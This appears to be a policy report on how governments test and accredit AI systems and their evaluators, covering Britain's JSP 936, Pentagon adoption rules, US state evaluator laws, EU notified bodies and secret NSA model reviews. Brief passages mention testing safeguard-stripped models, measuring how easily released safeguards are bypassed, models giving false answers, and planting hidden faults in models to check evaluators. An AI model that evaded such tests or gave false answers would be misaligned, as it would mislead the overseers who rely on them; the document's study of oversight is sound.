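By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to join a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign", according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). The campaign appears to build on the pilot. Companies whose models pass could have an advantage in winning contracts, because agencies would regard those models as vetted for operational use. The campaign lasts three times as long as the Pentagon now allows for adopting a new frontier model.

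### Britain's JSP 936

In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence issued the first part of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), Britain's main policy on military AI. The policy centres on the "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system has shown acceptable performance. Testers must cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. A separate team verifies the model with data the developers did not use. The ministry adds that developers may need to over-represent rare cases in their data so that the model learns to handle them.

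The policy sets no single pass mark. A system may make some mistakes if the overall outcome is still acceptable, and its developers can argue that it is no riskier than whatever it replaces. If human planners got only 75 per cent of fuel plans right in wartime, 78.4 per cent might be good enough, as long as the system's mistakes were no worse than theirs. Where the uncertainty is too great, the ministry forbids the use of AI. It also refuses to publish a list of compliant systems, because compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system. Buyers therefore can't look up an approved AI system the way they can look up an approved encryption module.

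The ministry admitted in 2024 that JSP 936 was in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Since then, each major defence organization has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to developing AI in line with JSP 936. The second part of the policy is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree, a military ethics resource. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the first part's requirements and the practical difficulties of applying them. JSP 936 remained the main framework in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The ministry had promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

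### The Pentagon's case for speed

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The military services' own agencies still run the tests, but fewer people in the Pentagon can now independently check their plans and results.

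According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's January 2026 AI strategy required the military to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that are not set by law. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also called for deployment within about a month.

The case for this policy is that delay can also do harm. Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". Palantir's technology chief, whose company sells to the military, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for what he regards as the West's lost ability to deter China. If an adversary adopts each new model in a month and the Pentagon takes a year, American forces will always be several models behind. Rules written for aircraft can also be a poor fit for software that an office can switch off in minutes. *Putting Artificial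 Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from Britain's Defence Secretary and senior colleagues, similarly stresses the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's approach but think the Pentagon was right to remove many of the old barriers.

Toh and Ayoub object that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate the AI it is adopting so quickly. In May 2026, it increased the number of AI companies authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test staff and facilities. The June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Toh and Ayoub add that the department has "sharply curtailed" efforts to test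 major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators stop using a system after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. This is plausible, but they don't show how often it has happened. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Its age makes it weak evidence about current models, but the wide range supports their point that reliability depends on the task. The Pentagon has not shown that 30 days is enough to find the failures that matter.

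In practice, it has sometimes taken longer. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August, along with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The approval, for unclassified work, followed months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

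Passing security tests doesn't show that a system gives good answers. The GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and no single operational profile could represent all their work. A central office can check security once for everyone, but the offices that use the portal for important decisions would have to test it on their own tasks.

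### What Congress requires

Congress sets much of US defence policy through a yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for the 2026 fiscal year, signed in December 2025, requires a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team from across the department to write the framework |
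| 1 January 2027 | Name organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

The team must base the level of assessment on the risk of each use. This is sensible because the same model could draft a newsletter or help choose a target. But the framework is due about 17 months after the January 2026 strategy. If developers release new models every 90 days, the Pentagon could adopt five or six generations before the framework is finished.

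The compulsory assessment covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. It would therefore exclude a targeting tool used by 50 specialists, however dangerous its mistakes, but could include a popular tool for personnel records.

The same act directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI and to track how well their systems work, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed further changes in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The proposal would create a framework for rapidly deploying AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms. For AI that influences the use of force, it would also require new rules on testing and "rapid revalidation," which means quickly testing a system again after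 a change.

### The civilian agreement

Civilian agencies have a similar problem with lower stakes. A model that is good at general questions may be bad at checking grant applications. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, runs USAi, a secure AI platform for federal staff. In March 2026, GSA announced an agreement with CAISI to develop clearer and more consistent ways to measure AI systems before agencies use them.

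Under its agreement with GSA, CAISI supplies tools and advice on methods. It helps GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models by hand in real federal work. The two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can apply to their own missions. The agreement helps agencies run their own tests but doesn't create a certificate or a list of accredited laboratories. This approach probably suits a government with thousands of different tasks, but the results will depend on whether each agency has the staff and time for testing.

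### What different missions can share

Much of a mission test can be the same everywhere, even if the test cases are not.

| Part of the test | What missions can share | What each mission has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Rules for collecting, checking and hiding them | The cases themselves |
| Score | The formula and the margin of error | The frequency of each kind of case |
| Pass marks | A rule that officials set them before testing | The marks |
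| Errors | A common list of types | Which errors are acceptable, and how often |
| Users | A method for measuring how many mistakes they catch | The people, their training and their workload |
| Tools | Software for running tests, checking graders and keeping records | The mission's data and equipment |

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, proposes a common way to organize the evidence. A team states explicit claims about its system and attaches the evidence for each one, such as security test reports and the origin of the training data. The team keeps the claims up to date while the system is in service. Two units could use the same format and still reach opposite decisions about the same model, because one could tolerate a mistake that would be disastrous for the other.

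A common report format would also make results easier to reuse, and Congress wants the Pentagon to reuse other agencies' assessments. The report would have to give results for each condition as well as the average, so that each unit can apply its own operational profile.

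## Who accredits the people who test AI?

Almost nobody accredits AI testers yet. California has passed a law to designate qualified AI evaluators, but the law doesn't require any developer to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, but each developer will choose its own, and no authority will have checked the auditors' competence. In Europe, governments approve the bodies that certify some AI systems, but at the start of 2026 those bodies still lacked many of the technical standards they need.

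Most of the American proposals concern independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that an authority licenses or designates to check whether an AI system meets stated criteria. This is close to accreditation, because the authority first decides whether the organization is competent. Registration is weaker, since it mainly puts an evaluator's name and details on a public list.

### Laws and bills in the United States

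Kalkar and colleagues list eight state and federal measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Stage | Who approves the evaluator | Who must undergo evaluation | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Nobody | |
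| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five bodies | Nobody | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody, as the law only orders a study of IVOs | Nobody | |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | State attorney general | Nobody | |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Developers of frontier models | Every six months |
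| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers | Every six months |

California enacted both of its laws on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state agency until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria, so the first designations may come later. The agency must consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the developer's control. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. NVLAP, by contrast, accredits laboratories to run tests that somebody else has already written. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessments. The final law has no such commission, and two designated IVOs may well assess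 the same model by different methods.

The other Californian law covers audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out such an audit from 2029 without registering. The agency doesn't have to test auditors' competence before registering them, though it can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the list. The rules of conduct are stricter, and bar auditors from judging their own work or assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the past 12 months. Auditors must also report anything they couldn't examine. A draft would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit.

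Of these state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

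The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements for writing, publishing and following a safety framework, but does not have to test the developer's models. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its framework, so a developer with weak thresholds could pass. But an audit of procedures doesn't go out of date with every release. Leading developers release a model about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' figures, so about six would appear between yearly audits.

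The maximum penalty under Illinois's AI safety law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Most developers will probably comply anyway, because the audit summaries are public and few would want to explain a missing one.

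Connecticut is running a pilot (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) and will have the pilot's results evaluated before deciding what to do next. Companies that pass can use that result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. Ohio's bill would let the attorney general revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, which is useful because a test can become too easy within a year.

The two federal proposals would combine licensing with compulsory evaluation. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection might encourage new firms to enter a risky business, but it would also remove a reason to be careful.

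Anthropic has circulated a rival bill in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A lot would therefore depend on evaluators whose competence nobody has checked. A weak evaluator could miss the danger, and a developer could dispute a correct finding by questioning the evaluator's qualifications.

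### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies to show that "high-risk" AI systems meet its requirements before selling them. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company assesses the system itself. For some, including certain systems that identify people or infer their emotions, a notified body may have to do the assessment. A notified body is an organization, usually a private company, that a national authority has judged competent and reported to the European Commission.

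A company with a biometric system can avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows official European standards in full, but those standards are late. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reported in January that the set was still incomplete and that certifiers lacked objective criteria without it. Until the standards are finished, notified bodies have more systems to assess and fewer criteria for assessing them.

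Autischer and colleagues tried to certify a system without the standards. They rebuilt software that reads facial expressions for an art installation, then assessed its reliability and fairness, two of the six areas in a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Their tests exposed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation, and the improved version satisfied the questionnaire in both areas. The exercise improved the system but couldn't establish that it complied with the law, because the questionnaire is not an official standard.

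Notified bodies also don't certify the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, whose developers have separate duties under the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar duties in places without a leading AI developer of their own. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty had a binding requirement for model developers to carry out evaluations. Several had set up public bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of these had the power to act on what they found.

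### What an accreditor would have to check

An accreditor would have to check whether an evaluator's methods work, whether its staff can use them, whether it can get the evidence it needs, and whether it is impartial.

Methods are the hardest part, because a laboratory can run a test perfectly and still learn little if the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Kalkar and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance covers the computer models that predict how a reactor behaves in an accident. One check is to compare the predictions with experimental data. The equivalent for AI would be to check whether test scores predict how a system performs in use. For example, if an evaluator tests AI tutors with a program that plays the pupil, somebody should compare the results with those from real pupils.

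Few methods for assessing AI have this kind of evidence behind them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer one of the more complete procedures in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It includes interview questions for everyone from managers to users, a table of best practices and a report template. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found specific problems in both. They also interviewed six experts about the procedure. The results are promising, but two trials by the procedure's designers can't show that other assessors would reach the same conclusions.

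An evaluator who is good at testing hacking ability may know nothing about how children learn, so Kalkar and colleagues propose that each designation cover only defined kinds of work. They also warn that the pool of qualified people is small. Many evaluators come from the same professional and social circles as developers' staff and share their ideas about which risks matter. Suppose each of two evaluators misses a certain fault 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time. If they share training and blind spots, the figure could be close to 10 per cent, and the second evaluation would find almost nothing that the first had missed.

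Evaluators only partly control what evidence they can see. The Illinois law entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit provisions don't name anyone to settle disagreements about what is necessary. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list the evidence it needs before testing starts and that any dispute go to an arbitrator. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents.

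An organization that uses an AI system may also lack the evidence needed to evaluate it. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. Kalkar and colleagues write that when the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time. An accreditor can check that an evaluator knows what data to request, but only a law or a contract can force the developer to provide it.

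### Proficiency testing for AI

To compare laboratories on the same item, an independent organization normally runs a round of proficiency testing under an international standard called ISO/IEC 17043. For AI, the organizer could give five laboratories the same frozen model and the same 400 tasks. It would score each laboratory with the formula

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organizer considers reasonable. By convention, a z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 is a failure. If the accepted success rate is 62 per cent and σ is 3 points, a laboratory that reports 52 per cent has a z-score of about −3.3 and fails.

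The laboratories need to use the same tasks. If each drew its own 400 tasks, the results of two equally good laboratories could differ by nearly seven percentage points by chance. Even with the same tasks, results may differ because laboratories choose different prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and graders. The organizer could distinguish the effects of these choices from mistakes by holding two rounds. In one, every laboratory would use identical settings, so any large difference would point to a mistake in running or marking the test. In the other, each laboratory would choose its own settings, which would show how well it can bring out the model's abilities.

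X is harder to determine. A chemist can prepare a water sample with a known amount of nitrogen, but nobody knows a new model's true ability. The organizer could use the laboratories' average, but the laboratories might all be wrong in the same way. For some tests, the organizer could do better by training a model to misbehave in ways that only the organizer knows, then counting how many of these faults each laboratory finds.

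Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such tests in an evaluator's ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, because people may take more care when they know someone is checking them. An organizer could offer an old model under a new name, as long as the evaluator hadn't tested that model before.

In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to develop common testing methods. No laboratory's accreditation depended on the result.

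### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Developers currently decide whether to have an outside evaluation, and they usually choose and pay the evaluator. They may also control how much time the evaluator gets and what it can publish. An evaluator that wants more work has a reason to avoid upsetting developers.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky packages got top ratings, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed. The US government had officially recognized these agencies, which didn't prevent the problem and may have made investors more trusting.

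The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign the auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, support new firms, and pay for audits with fees from developers that opt in. The proposal gives the main job to private firms partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

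An opt-in scheme is easier to start, but a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Kalkar and colleagues want fees to be compulsory. They would also separate the body that designates evaluators from the administrator that hires them. Their scheme would work like this:

1. Companies pay into a common fund, with larger fees for larger or more complex work.
2. The administrator invites bids for an evaluation. Each bidder submits a plan with its question, methods and the evidence it needs.
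3. A committee rejects plans that are technically inadequate and compares the cost of the rest.
4. The company can object if the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays as the evaluator completes each stage, whatever the result.

An evaluator would get no bonus for finding more faults, because a bonus would give it a reason to exaggerate. It also couldn't sell the company advice on fixing them. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

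Assigning evaluators to developers would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, as vendors can with security laboratories. But there is a reasonable case for letting developers choose, because they know which evaluators understand their systems and can keep secrets, and they can hire one quickly. If bidding took 30 days and testing another 30, the result would arrive just as a developer on a two-month cycle released its next model. The administrator could avoid this by assigning evaluators for a year at a time. Financial auditing, which supporters of assignment often cite, is a better precedent for supervising evaluators closely than for assigning them. Public companies in the United States choose and pay their own auditors, and a separate board funded by compulsory fees inspects the auditors' work.

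California and Illinois both still let companies pay their testers directly but ban fees that depend on the result. The ban prevents the crudest kind of pressure on testers, but it doesn't address their hope of being hired again, which can influence them without being written into a contract.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what the evaluators may publish had already begun.

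An evaluator embedded in the company can examine a model before release, read internal records and question the engineers who built it. The evaluator can also follow a model through development instead of starting from scratch a few weeks before launch. An outside laboratory would find this hard to match when a developer releases a model every two months.

Under this arrangement, the developer decides who gets in, what they see and how long they stay. People who work beside the developer's staff every day may also come to see problems as the staff do. Anthropic has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which lets the company decide how much is enough. Kalkar and colleagues fear that, as evaluations on these terms become normal, independent evaluation will mainly serve developers. They also warn that letting developers choose and pay their evaluators could devalue independent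 verification. Leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed this practice in a "voluntary accord".

However, evaluators can work inside a developer's offices and still be assigned independently. A clearinghouse could choose the team, pay it and guarantee its right to publish, while the developer provided desks and access. Evaluators would still need to rotate between companies so that none became too attached to one.

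### Should governments license evaluators now?

The case for licensing auditors now is that audits will begin whether or not the auditors are licensed. The Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due, so developers will probably have to hire their first auditors before California has designated any. Licensing could at least exclude firms with conflicts of interest, poor security or no relevant staff. A firm deadline also gives people a reason to train and invest. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois date leaves about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the necessary expertise.

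Opponents reply that a licence would make weak methods look reliable. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She predicted that a registry would encourage uneven audits and create distrust. The Chamber has an interest in delay because it represents businesses that would have to pay for audits. But researchers who want more evaluation agree with her about the standards. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist, and Kim and colleagues write that the training and accreditation of AI auditors are at an early stage.

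One option, favoured by Kalkar and colleagues, is to license evaluators in stages. An authority can already check an evaluator's finances, security, record-keeping and staff qualifications. It could add approved methods one at a time, as evidence for them appears, and limit each licence to the work the evaluator has shown it can do. Kalkar and colleagues would also have the authority inspect a mix of random, high-risk and disputed evaluations, and make evaluators redo poor work at their own expense.

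Staged licensing depends on people understanding what a licence covers. California's laws require public notices that the state doesn't endorse the auditors on its register or any AI system, but a company's advertisement is likely to mention the licence and leave out the notice. Waiting to license evaluators has a similar problem, because a developer can already advertise an evaluation by a firm that nobody has examined. Some of the evidence opponents want will also be hard to collect until evaluators start submitting their work for inspection.

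It seems better to license evaluators' conduct now, but to give the licence little legal force until their methods have been tested. SB 813 comes close to this, because an audit under its standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't settle the case. A court can still consider whether the audit's methods were sound. The immunity in the Great American AI Act would be much harder to justify, because it would protect careless evaluators before anyone had a dependable way to identify them.

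## How does the United States test AI models in secret?

The United States tests unreleased AI models in two overlapping ways. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, evaluates them under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes on classified systems. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has also been responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling, with the help of a classified benchmark. Developers take part voluntarily, at least officially. The government has published neither the benchmark nor the rules for taking part, so outsiders can learn a fair amount about how the system is organized but very little about whether the tests work.

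### CAISI's agreements with developers

In 2024, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements left out other leading developers and did not make the testing public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements and, on 5 May 2026, announced further ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

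Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version might refuse to break into a test server, and the tester couldn't tell whether it was capable of doing so. A version without safeguards shows the skill more clearly. But the public can't normally use that version, so a separate test has to measure how hard it is to get around the safeguards on the released model.

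Experts from other parts of government can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to address national security risks from AI. Their involvement probably helps a good deal, because a NIST scientist may not know which steps in an attack the intelligence agencies consider difficult. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, though NIST did not say how many had taken place.

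### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May 2026, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like aspects of it", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The government had considered a review period of 90 days, but the order allows only 30, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

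The testing provisions are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system that works roughly like this:

1. A developer contacts the government about a model that is still in development.
2. The government uses a classified benchmarking process to assess the model's cyber capabilities. If they reach a certain threshold, the model is a "covered frontier model".
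3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An electricity company, for example, might get early access so that it can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting White House officials, CISA and others. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold. It doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model has reached that threshold, but presumably the NSA does that too.

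The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The 30-day limit also applies only to covered models, and the government has to test a model first to find out whether it is covered. The order sets no time limit for that first test. If it took two weeks, and trusted partners had the model for a month after the 30-day review, the process would last 74 days, which is longer than the roughly two months between a leading developer's releases. Developers could avoid most of the delay by starting the process while they are still working on the model.

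The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent would not be covered. CAISI tests for chemical and biological risks under its own agreements, but the order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, only a consulting role.

### How voluntary the system is

Section 3 doesn't authorize the government to require a licence or advance permission for new models, but it doesn't stop officials from using other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The framework wasn't finished then, so the government evidently had other ways to stop a model.

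Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. This seems likely for companies that sell to the government, but less likely for developers that have no government customers or publish their models for anyone to download.

A developer that takes part has little protection against a bad decision. The order creates no appeals process and no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can only try to persuade the NSA to change its mind, whereas a laboratory that loses its NVLAP accreditation can appeal to the director of NIST.

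The voluntary approach could also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### A framework that only the participants have read

CAISI's publications had been one of the few ways outsiders could learn what government testers found. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked White House officials in June about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Scale AI's DualChem results have appeared since then, but they came from a company's benchmark, not the government's own evaluations.

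A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework for developers was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House invited them and other companies to a meeting about it. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Much of the rest of the industry still did not know which models it covered, where the threshold was or who the trusted partners were.

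The government was already testing models before release. According to Forlini, it worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

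In September, even people close to the process told Axios that they still didn't know how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model or how to define a covered frontier model (*Scoop*, 2026). One said, in effect, that developers would know when they were making one. A large company with regular contacts in Washington can probably manage with that, but a small developer can't work out whether its model is covered, because that depends on a secret test and a secret threshold.

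### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, replied by email ten days later, Protect Democracy (2026) told the court. The group sued on 1 September. In its complaint, it called the system a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

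The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly everything, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Readers could learn little except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the remaining records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it had done so despite the agreement. The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, summarizes the list:

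| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Government's reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

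This list is more informative than the 132 pages. The messages name partners that could use a covered model before its release, so the government has treated at least one model as covered. It was already clearing partners on 25 June, five weeks before it finished the seven-page framework. The names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and the government approves them.

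The draft order, which dates from three days after the cancelled signing ceremony, is the only record the government offered about its legal authority for the framework. A truly voluntary arrangement needs little legal authority, but the government would need much more to stop a company from releasing a model.

The government's national security argument also goes further than the order, which calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't use that word for the framework. A court could decide whether anything in the seven pages justifies keeping them secret. Bot Mutiny had found no such ruling by early November.

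### Reports of models held back

In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force will consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its 120-day deadline would fall around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Clayton therefore leads the government's work on AI policy while also overseeing the intelligence agencies, including the one that sets the threshold.

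*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, makes the most serious claim so far about the secret tests, that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei names neither the models nor the sources. The suspension that the Congressional Research Service described makes the claim about rejected models more believable, but it is only one case, and VandeHei claims several. It is also unclear what "rejected" means in a system that developers can supposedly ignore. The government might have ordered a company not to release a model, or expressed concern and left the company to decide.

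The same article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether they all did. A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two people who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research.

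The NSA responded on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The agency could have asked for a pause in one line of research and still believe that it isn't slowing AI in general, so the denial doesn't settle whether the pause happened. It is even weaker evidence about the rejected models.

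### The shortage of classified computers

Testing a model on its developer's computers would reveal the classified questions, so the government has to run the model on a classified network with the same kind of advanced chips the developer uses.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that a chip shortage was making it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test and use the newest models on classified networks. Those networks run mainly on Amazon's cloud. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services in 2025.

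A rough calculation shows how a shortage could affect the 30-day review. Suppose a benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, the tester runs each one ten times, and each attempt takes eight hours. That is

200 × 10 × 8 = 16,000 hours

of running time. With enough chips to run 50 copies of the model at once, the test takes about 13 days. With enough for only ten, it takes 67 days. The agency needs to run at least 23 copies to finish within 30 days, and twice as many if two developers submit models at the same time. If it has fewer, it must drop some tasks or repeat them less often, which makes the result less certain.

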